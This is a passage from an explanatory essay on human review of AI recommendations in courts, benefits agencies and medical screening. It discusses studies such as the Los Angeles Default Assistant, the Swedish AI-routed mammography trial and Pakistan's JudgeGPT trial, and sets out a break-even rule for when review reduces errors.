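A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may let it influence how they judge everything else. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to counter this, which they call *cognitive forcing*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

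These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An agency that chose its software by staff preference might therefore reject the version that worked best.

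The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a benefits office, forcing a first judgment might help officials who already read files carefully more than those who prefer to get through them quickly. An agency should look at the results for individual officials, because the average could improve while the weakest reviews stayed the same.

Forcing also takes time. For an official with 60 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each adds half an hour. A full first judgment takes far longer, because the official has to do the whole job before getting any help from the software. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

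Having judges write down their own view before opening the AI recommendation is easiest to justify in bail and sentencing, where they have to form an independent view anyway. It takes a minute or two and leaves a record of what the judge would have decided alone. For a long draft judgment, the judge could note a provisional answer on each disputed issue. It is uncertain how much judges would gain, because the experiment with meals used laypeople and a task with no serious consequences.

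Changing the screen layout may be an easier alternative. For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues put all the AI's advice in a separate panel to encourage people to try the question first. These participants were more inclined to use the advice to check their own answer than participants judging reviews, who saw the AI's suggestion on the answer buttons. The tasks also differed, so the layout may explain only part of this result.

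### Parts that a person can check

Dividing a decision into specific, checkable questions makes evidence more useful and shows a supervisor where the reviewer and the software disagreed. For example, "Should this claimant win?" is hard to verify, but a reviewer can answer "Does the complaint give the date of the last payment?" by checking a particular page.

The way a decision is divided for review has to follow the law. Eligibility for a benefit often depends on a list of conditions, each with its own evidence. Sentencing is different because the judge has to weigh the offence, the harm and the offender's circumstances together. Software could still help verify the facts the judge weighs, such as the dates of earlier convictions.

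Even a low error rate on each requirement adds up when a case must meet all of them. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of judging each of seven requirements correctly, and the mistakes are independent, the reviewer gets all seven right in only about 70% of cases. A reviewer using a checklist can also miss contradictions between parts of a case. A tenancy agreement and a rent ledger may each pass inspection even though they name different tenants, unless the checklist requires the reviewer to compare them.

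In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to correct mistakes discouraged people from flagging them, so separating the two jobs may help. An official could mark a date as doubtful with one click and leave the recalculation to the software or a colleague, as long as the case could not proceed until someone had resolved the doubt.

### Cases that need closer review

Reviewers don't automatically focus on the cases where they are most useful. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people who had marked student work to oversee an AI marker, with 20 minutes for 82 answers. Most began by re-marking every answer, then realised they could not finish and found the work frustrating. Several blamed the format, which looked like ordinary marking, and some said they knew too little about the AI to decide where to look.

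The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and to look closely at students who had only just failed. They also expected more mistakes among answers given full marks or zero. One suggestion was to include a button for changing a mark but not one for accepting it, so that nobody would feel obliged to review everything.

That arrangement puts a human on the loop, because the mark stands if nobody acts. It would suit an office that checks automatic benefit awards, but not a court where a judge must decide every case. Nobody tested whether the paper designs catch more errors. The workshops are better evidence that staff need to know whether their job is to decide each case or to find the ones the software got wrong.

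Reviewers can catch most of an AI's errors by checking the recommendations it is least confident about. The AI in Bansal and colleagues' experiment got 8 of 50 beer reviews wrong. Seven of the mistakes were among the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so a person could have found those seven by checking half the reviews. The eighth was among the answers it was most confident about. To learn how often confident recommendations are wrong, an agency also needs to check a random sample of them.

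Reviewers can also decide how closely to check a recommendation by whether it is positive or negative. Fok and Weld describe a person who knows that a tool almost never gives a false positive, so they accept its positive answers and examine the negative ones. A benefits agency whose software is rarely wrong when it recommends granting a claim, but often wrong when it recommends refusing one, could spend most of its staff time on refusals. The harm from a mistake matters too, so a refusal that would leave someone homeless deserves a closer look even when the software reports high confidence.

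### The Default Assistant in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a tool for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant has not responded, and only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

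The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. Three law students examined each case, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority decided whether the case met each requirement. In 4% of cases, a major defect, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline, should have prevented judgment. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have had to correct before judgment. A random sample of 92 requests included six with a major defect, and the court had not rejected any of those six on that ground.

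The Default Assistant finds its evidence before it reaches a conclusion:

1. Software converts the scanned file, which averages 55 pages, into text and stores it page by page.
2. For each question, the software retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model extracts the quotations and tables needed to answer the question.
4. The software searches for each extract in the file. It discards any that it cannot find and replaces the rest with the exact original text.
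5. GPT-4.1 uses only these verified extracts to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation with citations.

The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page, and then records a decision on each question. A requirement fails if any part of it fails.

The search in step 4 removes invented quotations, but it cannot show that the evidence is complete. If step 2 misses a bank statement with a different payment date, the recommendation may be wrong even if every quotation is genuine. A "Not Satisfied" recommendation is also harder to verify, because the reviewer may have to look through the file for evidence the software missed.

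To test the tool, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, in at most ten minutes each. The table shows how often the students alone, the AI alone and the students with the AI were right about each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the last payment date, and a claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
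| Evidence of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Evidence of the debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Evidence of every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| A valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| A request no higher than the complaint allows | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by 25.9%, or 12.8 seconds. That works out to a little over four minutes for the seven requirements with the assistant and almost six without it. Requiring students to complete their own review first would have cancelled out the time saved.

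The students with the AI did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although the advantage was small and not statistically significant. That is still better than the average result in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

Most of the improvement on the payment date came from wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases. The published rates imply that students alone missed 3 of 32 defects and wrongly rejected about 42 valid cases. With the assistant, they missed 1 defect and wrongly rejected about 23 valid cases. The improvement mainly helped debt buyers with valid claims.

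On the requirement about the amount requested, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defective requests, compared with 11 for students alone, but they also wrongly rejected about five more valid ones. Missing a defective request can do more harm than rejecting a valid one, because an inflated judgment can come out of the defendant's wages, whereas a wrong rejection may only delay the claimant. The tool was therefore more valuable here than its one-point gain in accuracy suggests.

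Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they still followed some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had reviewed correctly. On the payment date, the AI was right 87% of the time and students alone 78%. The formula for perfect verification gives about 97% for students who could recognise every correct recommendation, but students using the AI reached only 88%. Part of the shortfall may be due to files that were difficult for both the AI and the students, but the citations clearly did not make every mistake easy to see.

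The result is also hard to transfer to the court because the trial's conditions were different. The students were new to these cases, while court staff may have handled hundreds. Both groups of students used an explicit checklist, which is not standard in the court and may have improved accuracy on its own. They also had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. Court staff reject very few requests, so in the court the tool would have fewer false alarms to prevent and more missed defects to catch.

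Defects were rare in the test cases, with only six in the records of who had owned the debt and none in the sworn declarations or the evidence of agreement. The trial therefore could not show whether students would catch missing evidence of those kinds. Changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender altered the AI's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the researchers did not test whether the change affected the students.

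GPT-4.1, which got every Wyoming version of the car crash case wrong, is now an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may be less alert to rare ones. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff keep checking the citations once they are used to the tool.

They also worry that the software could make it harder to change how the court interprets the law. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter interpretation of the rules on hearsay evidence. If the software contains the old interpretation, somebody has to rewrite and test that part before the judges can rely on it again. The researchers built each requirement as a separate module to make such changes easier.

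### Mammograms with one reader or two

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested AI routing on a much larger scale. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI risk score determined the number of readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

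| AI risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | Available after a first look |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Available after a first look |

Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks until they had read the image. If a mammogram was in the riskiest 1%, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

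*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, a 29% higher detection rate with no significant increase in false positives. The AI group also did 44% fewer readings, about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. It counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results showed that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and healthy women were equally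 likely to get a correct all-clear in both groups.

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the routing, the hidden marks or the instruction to call back the riskiest 1%. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of scanner in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

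Researchers have tested other ways to divide the work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human and AI opinions independent but saves less work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same study, one radiologist plus AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. It advises against using a pooled result from the prospective trials because they addressed different questions.

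Courts could copy several features of the Swedish procedure. At least one person reads every case, a second reads those most likely to contain a problem, and only experienced staff work alone. Recall is also a good model for handling a suspected defect. A radiologist can recall a woman for further tests without first deciding from the image that she has cancer. Similarly, a court attorney who doubts a claim could ask the debt buyer for the missing document before anyone accepts or rejects the claim.

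Courts would find it harder than cancer screening programmes to discover what their reviewers had missed. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms or appears at a later screening, but a defendant who never responded to a claim may never learn that the judgment was defective. A court would therefore have to keep auditing a random sample of files, including those the AI rated as safe. Unlike tumours, debt buyers can also adapt to the software. A company that files thousands of claims could learn which wording keeps its claims away from the second reader.

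Los Angeles could route requests by predicted risk without hiring anyone. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year. If attorneys spent three minutes on each of the 27,000 requests with the lowest predicted risk, they would have 13 minutes for each of the other 3,000, nearly as long as the law students took in the audit. If 4% of all requests have a major defect, that is about 1,200 a year, and the plan would work only if the AI put most of them among the 3,000. Three minutes would also have to be enough to review each of the 27,000, and the students needed more than four even with the assistant.

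## Training, time and supervision for reviewers

Reviewers need training, enough hours, practice at working without the software, and managers who accept their share of the blame. A court or agency has to provide these itself, because no vendor can build them into the interface. For example, having thirteen minutes to review a risky file will not help a Los Angeles attorney who doesn't know the usual errors in a debt buyer's paperwork, or whose manager complains about every rejected request.

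### An evening course for Pakistan's judges

The best evidence on training judges to use AI comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial in 118 courts with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers worked with the national judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and passes the ten most relevant extracts to the model. The answer cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

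The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Average use by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | Nearly 60 log-ins, more than 200 prompts |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | About 20 log-ins, fewer than 50 prompts |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | None |

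The targeted course had six 90-minute evening classes over three weeks, plus assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked JudgeGPT's output against the sources. Judges who took this course used the tool about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course.

The course also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise a text, and to ask fewer open legal questions that named no particular statute or precedent. Their teachers had warned them that the model was especially likely to invent answers to such questions. A judge can easily check an improved paragraph against the original, though checking a summary takes more work.

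Nearly 60% of prompts were requests to explain law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges handed over core judicial work, such as assessing which decision was right or writing an order with little input of their own. The rules in England and Wales would forbid many requests in this last group. Judges made such requests even though most of those with access had taken a course on responsible use.

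District courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Judges with the tool did not report a heavier workload or more hours of research.

This result is weaker evidence about training than the figures on use. The court records end in December 2024, and the two comparison groups only started their courses in February 2025, so the researchers had to compare districts with more and fewer early trainees. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the tool. The increase is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each of them resolved about 30% more cases using roughly five prompts a week. Judges volunteered for the programme, so districts with many trainees may have differed in other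 ways, although Mehmood and colleagues found only small differences in earlier years.

### What appeals and text scores leave out

Resolving more cases is no improvement if more of the decisions are wrong, so Mehmood and colleagues checked the appeal rate for signs of this. When the share of trained judges in a district was 20 percentage points higher, there were about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. This decrease was less than 1% and was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

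Appeal rates are a poor measure of correctness because they depend on who can afford to appeal and who realises that something went wrong. They can also fall without any decision improving. Suppose a court resolves 1,000 cases a year and 20 of them are appealed. If it then resolves another 60 undisputed cases without further appeals, the rate drops from 20 to 18.9 per 1,000. Better-written decisions could also lower the rate by persuading people who should have won that they had no case. The appeals in the Pakistani records went to other judges in the same trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

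The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions through the courses and used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who took the targeted course, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other, so its ratings capture something that lawyers value. But a reader can't tell from the opinion alone whether the judge misreported a witness or ignored a document. A tool that improves the prose could therefore raise the ratings even if the decisions were no better.

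### Warnings and practice

A printed warning costs much less than nine hours of classes. Wisconsin has required one in any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score since the *Loomis* ruling. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warning's effect on 878 Americans with jury experience, who considered bail in fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

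The warning changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but it did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Putting the warning in plain language or adding that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference.

When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and a reward for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but the drop was larger when the advice was closer to the truth. The participants were laypeople, and judges may respond differently. The study also concerned bail, while Wisconsin's rule applies to sentencing.

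Longer training has limits too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them.

Reviewers will probably learn more from their own tool's mistakes than from general lessons about AI. Before starting, a benefits official could work through thirty old files, including some that the software got wrong, and then find out which errors they missed. Officials also need to hear what happened to the decisions they signed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that a robot's control system really is a loop, with information going one way and instructions coming back. The outcome of a decision about a person does not routinely return to anyone. An agency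 can change this by telling officials about every successful appeal against a decision they signed, including decisions where they agreed with the software.

Training cannot replace job experience. In *Beyond Human in the Loop*, the American judge Scott Schlegel criticises the assumption that any human oversight is enough, especially for drafts of judicial opinions. A new clerk can check that a cited case exists, but may need years of practice to notice that a draft omits the argument that usually wins such disputes.

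### Hours for checking

An agency can estimate how many reviewers it needs by dividing the total review time by the hours each reviewer has available. Checking 20,000 recommended refusals a year at 12 minutes each takes 4,000 hours. If each official has 1,250 hours a year for this work, the agency needs 3.2 officials, or four in practice.

If the agency can pay for only two officials, they will have seven and a half minutes for each of the 20,000 refusals, which is too little to check them all thoroughly, even if they are instructed to. The agency could instead have them check 12,500 properly and choose which 7,500 receive less scrutiny, or it could stop using the software for some kinds of claim.

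Software that speeds up drafting can leave less time for checking each case. On average, the judges in the Pakistani trial decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing. That is roughly 37 minutes per case. A judge who resolved 30% more cases in the same hours would have about 28 minutes for each. That may be enough if JudgeGPT does much of the drafting, but the judge may also be reading less of the file.

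Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves at least $10 for every dollar it costs, counting the salaries of the extra judges courts would otherwise need. The estimate leaves out the cost of wrong decisions. A court with savings of that size could pay a second judge to review a sample of the rulings. But if managers respond to faster drafting by raising everyone's quota, they leave no savings to spend on checking.

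### Skills that fade without use

Reviewers may also lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study found that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall.

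*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no similar effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
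| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. However, the estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the 2025 study. These doctors also performed only about 180 examinations each with AI, far fewer than they would over several years of routine use.

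These studies are a reason to watch for a decline in skill among legal reviewers, but they don't show that one is happening, because reading a case file is a different skill from examining an image. A benefits office could have each official decide a few cases a month from the file, without an AI recommendation. This would keep officials in practice and let supervisors check whether unaided decisions were getting worse.

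New staff need more of this practice than experienced staff do, because a clerk who has only ever corrected AI drafts may never learn to reason through a case without one. The trial in Norway doesn't show how AI affects people who work with it from their first day, since even its "inexperienced" doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

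Giving reviewers training, time and practice is worthwhile only if it enables them to do the job, which Green doubts. He surveyed 41 policies: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on controversial American risk tools. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green found that such policies appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects them.

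He reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight tasks these policies give them, and concludes that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. For example, if a risk score is too unreliable to decide bail on its own, a rule giving a judge the final say makes it acceptable to use, even though nobody has shown that the judge can tell when the score is wrong.

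Green proposes a two-stage process for deciding whether an agency may use an algorithm. In the first stage, the agency rejects any tool that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even if a person would check its output. For any other tool, the agency must show in writing that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes this justification, and the public must review and approve it before the agency may use the tool.

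The first stage is demanding enough that Dane County's bail score would probably fail it, because the trial there found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. The Default Assistant might qualify for a pilot, since law students did better with it, but the court would need results from its own staff before using it routinely.

The second stage, public review, is less convincing. Chen and colleagues found that even a brief human review can make a process seem fair, so the public might approve the kind of arrangement Green worries about. Public pressure can also spoil a tool without stopping it, as happened with Pennsylvania's sentencing tool. Public review would work better if agencies had to report results that anyone can understand, such as how many wrong refusals reviewers caught in a test.

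### Where review has helped

Later experiments show that people can work well with AI. In the Swedish trial, breast cancer screening with AI found more cancers than the standard two readings, and required fewer readings. The law students using the Default Assistant were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on most requirements. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an earlier randomised trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

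Results are less encouraging when the reviewer has to reason through a whole case. In another randomised trial in the same review, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those without it.

Green's claim about people's abilities is therefore too broad for tasks in which a reviewer can check something specific, such as a mark on an image or a date in a file. This does little to weaken his proposal, because researchers discovered these successes by testing people and tools together, as his first stage requires.

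Approval of one model should not cover its replacement, because reviewers who improved the old model's results may worsen those of a more accurate model. An agency would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor made a major change.

Removing the reviewer also does harm. Suppose software wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 claims, and hurried officials catch only 60 of the errors. The review is poor, but without it another 60 people would lose money the agency owes them. The agency would also lose the chance to hear an explanation before the refusal took effect.

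This favours the reviewed software only if the alternative is worse. If officials working without software would have wrongly refused 100 claims, the 140 errors that remain are a worse result. On Green's reasoning, this is the right comparison, because the agency might never have introduced the software if it could not promise that a human would check it. An agency that already depends on its software and has no staff to replace it has a stronger reason to keep an imperfect review while it fixes the software.

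### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

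Suppose benefits software wrongly matches a claimant to a man with the same name who has £40,000 in savings, and recommends refusing the claim. The official reviewing the case has seven minutes and a screen that shows the total but not the bank record. The official signs the refusal, and the claimant is evicted. An inquiry finds the signature and a staff manual rule requiring officials to verify all data. The agency disciplines the official but leaves the matching rule, the screen and the caseload unchanged, so another official is likely to make the same mistake.

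Blame can also move the other way, from the official to the recommendation. Albright suggests this happened when Kentucky's bail judges could point to a lenient recommendation. But a junior official who defends a refusal by pointing to the recommendation may only be admitting that they did not check it.

To place blame fairly, an inquiry should ask whether the reviewer had the information, time and power to prevent the error. The official in the example had the power to reject the recommendation but could not see the bank record. The managers who accepted a screen without that record should answer for the mistake, along with the vendor whose software confused the two men.

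### Judges as overseers of their software

*Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines the skills, professional responsibilities, motivations and biases that judges bring to overseeing AI under the AI Act. Banks concludes that the task is too big for the judges who use a system to manage alone. A court might expect them to take it on because they have more authority than benefits officials, but Banks proposes a different way of involving them.

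*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, also argues against leaving oversight to individual judges, who may lack full control over the systems. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that combine human involvement in system design with human review.

Such a body could collect the judges' corrections and look for patterns in them, which Baum and Laux advise should be done by someone other than the decision-maker. If forty judges had each corrected a summary that left out the defence's medical evidence, the body could have the court switch off the summary feature until the vendor fixed it.

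An oversight body would need limits, because judges must be free to decide cases without outside pressure. If it published how often each judge overrode the software, some judges might follow the software to avoid attention. It could instead publish findings about the software and pass any concern about an individual judge to the court's usual complaints procedure. The body would need both judges and engineers. A small court system may struggle to spare them, so several courts might have to share one body.

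### Dividing the duties

The table assigns each duty to whoever has the power to carry it out. Some of these duties go beyond what the law requires.

| Who | Duties | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Practise on files with known errors; examine each case; report recurring faults and lack of time | Errors they had the information, time and power to prevent |
| Leadership of the court or agency | Test the tool with its own reviewers; provide training and enough staff; examine approvals as well as overrides; suspend a faulty tool | The decision to use the tool, and the conditions in which reviewers work |
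| Vendor | Disclose known weaknesses; show the evidence behind each output; provide logs; give notice before changing the model | Faults in the software, and claims about its accuracy |
| Outside auditor | Check whether reviewers catch errors; examine a random sample that includes unchallenged decisions; publish the findings | The accuracy and independence of the audit |

The vendor's responsibilities are hardest to separate from the leadership's. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the Act's division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A vendor can redesign a screen that encourages quick approval, but it cannot reduce the caseload or stop managers from questioning every override. The contract should therefore specify what each side will do if the logs show that reviewers are approving nearly every recommendation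 within a few seconds. For example, the vendor might have to change the screen within a month while the court halves the number of cases per reviewer.

An outside auditor has to test whether human oversight is effective, which ordinary audits rarely cover. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that auditors can use standards and thresholds to assess a system's documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy, but that traditional methods cannot easily establish whether oversight works. A training certificate shows only that an official attended a course. To find out whether the official can recognise a wrong refusal, the auditor has to add some wrong refusals to the cases the official reviews.

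## Measuring whether human review improves decisions

A reviewer who corrects 25 wrong recommendations but replaces 30 right ones with wrong decisions has made the decisions worse overall, even if they read every file carefully. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that any assessment of oversight must include the risks that people introduce when they intervene.

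### The break-even rule

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse a benefit, three rates determine whether review reduces errors:

- *a*, the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong;
- *c*, the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects;
- *b*, the share of the AI's right recommendations that the reviewer spoils by overriding them.

The final errors are the AI's mistakes that the reviewer misses, *a*(1 − *c*), plus the new mistakes that the reviewer makes, (1 − *a*)*b*:

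final error rate = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be *a*. Review therefore helps only if

*ac* > (1 − *a*)*b*

which means that the reviewer corrects more cases than they spoil.

Suppose reviewers correct half of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its right recommendations. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 50 errors. The reviewers correct 25 of them but overturn 19 of the 950 right recommendations, which leaves 44 errors, or 4.4%. If the vendor then reduces the AI's error rate to 2%, the same reviewers correct 10 of 20 errors but overturn about 20 of 980 right recommendations. The final error rate is 2.96%, almost 50% higher than the 2% without review.

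The table adds two more hypothetical reviews.

| AI wrong (*a*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Override rate | Final error rate | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 4.4% | 4.4% | Helps |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 2.96% | 2.96% | Harms |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 7.8% | Harms |
| 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 2.29% | 0.69% | Helps |

The override rate is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*b*. It equals the final error rate in the first two rows only because the reviewers correct exactly half the errors. A manager could not tell from override rates alone which reviews help. The review with a 4.4% override rate lowers the error rate, while the one with a 4.8% override rate raises it by more than half.

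The share of overrides that are right is a more useful measure. For yes-or-no decisions, the break-even rule is equivalent to requiring that more than half of the overrides be right. In the first row of the table 57% are right, and in the second only 34%. An agency can check this from a sample of overrides without knowing how accurate its AI is. This check does not work for decisions about the length of a sentence or a sum of money, because an override can replace one wrong figure with another.

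The more accurate an AI is, the fewer of its correct recommendations reviewers can wrongly change before review stops improving accuracy. If reviewers correct half of the AI's errors, that limit is 2.6% of correct recommendations when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1% when it is wrong 2% of the time, and 0.25% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Improving on a more accurate AI is probably even harder in practice than these figures suggest, because reviewers tend to become less vigilant as errors become rarer, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

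The rule counts all errors equally, which an agency may not want to do. Suppose the agency reviews only recommended refusals and considers a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as a payment to someone who is not entitled to it. In the second row of the table, the 10 wrongful refusals that reviewers correct then count as 50, against the roughly 20 wrongful payments they cause, so the review is worth keeping. The agency should set this ratio before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one that justifies its current practice.

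### Testing the person, the AI and the two together

The break-even rule compares reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, so it cannot show whether the agency should use AI at all. The agency needs the three-way comparison for that, especially because people working with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

An agency can run this comparison without letting the software decide any cases. The software produces a recommendation for every case, but officials see it only in a randomly chosen half. The agency can then compare what officials decide alone, what they decide with the AI, and what the AI recommended. To score all three, someone has to determine which answers were right.

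Researchers can evaluate bail decisions partly by checking whether people return to court and stay out of trouble after release. But if the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem* because the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes researchers can see. A judge who released only the ten safest arrestees of the year would have a perfect record, because researchers couldn't see which of the people kept in jail would also have complied if released.

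Randomising who sees the recommendation avoids the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a mistaken release, where someone on a signature bond then offends, and needless cash bail, where the judge requires cash from someone who would not have offended without it. The table shows a hypothetical trial with 1,000 arrestees in each group.

| Decision and outcome | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
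|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new offence | 580 | 600 |
| Signature bond, new offence | 170 | 160 |
| Cash bail, so the outcome on a signature bond is unknown | 250 | 240 |

The observed number of mistaken releases was 10 lower with the AI. Needless cash bail can't be counted directly, but because cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gave a signature bond to 580 of them without the AI and 600 with it, so the number who faced needless cash bail was *N* − 580 without the AI and *N* − 600 with it. That is a reduction of about 20, whatever the value of *N*. The AI therefore prevented about 30 errors in total, although the number of errors remaining in either group is unknown.

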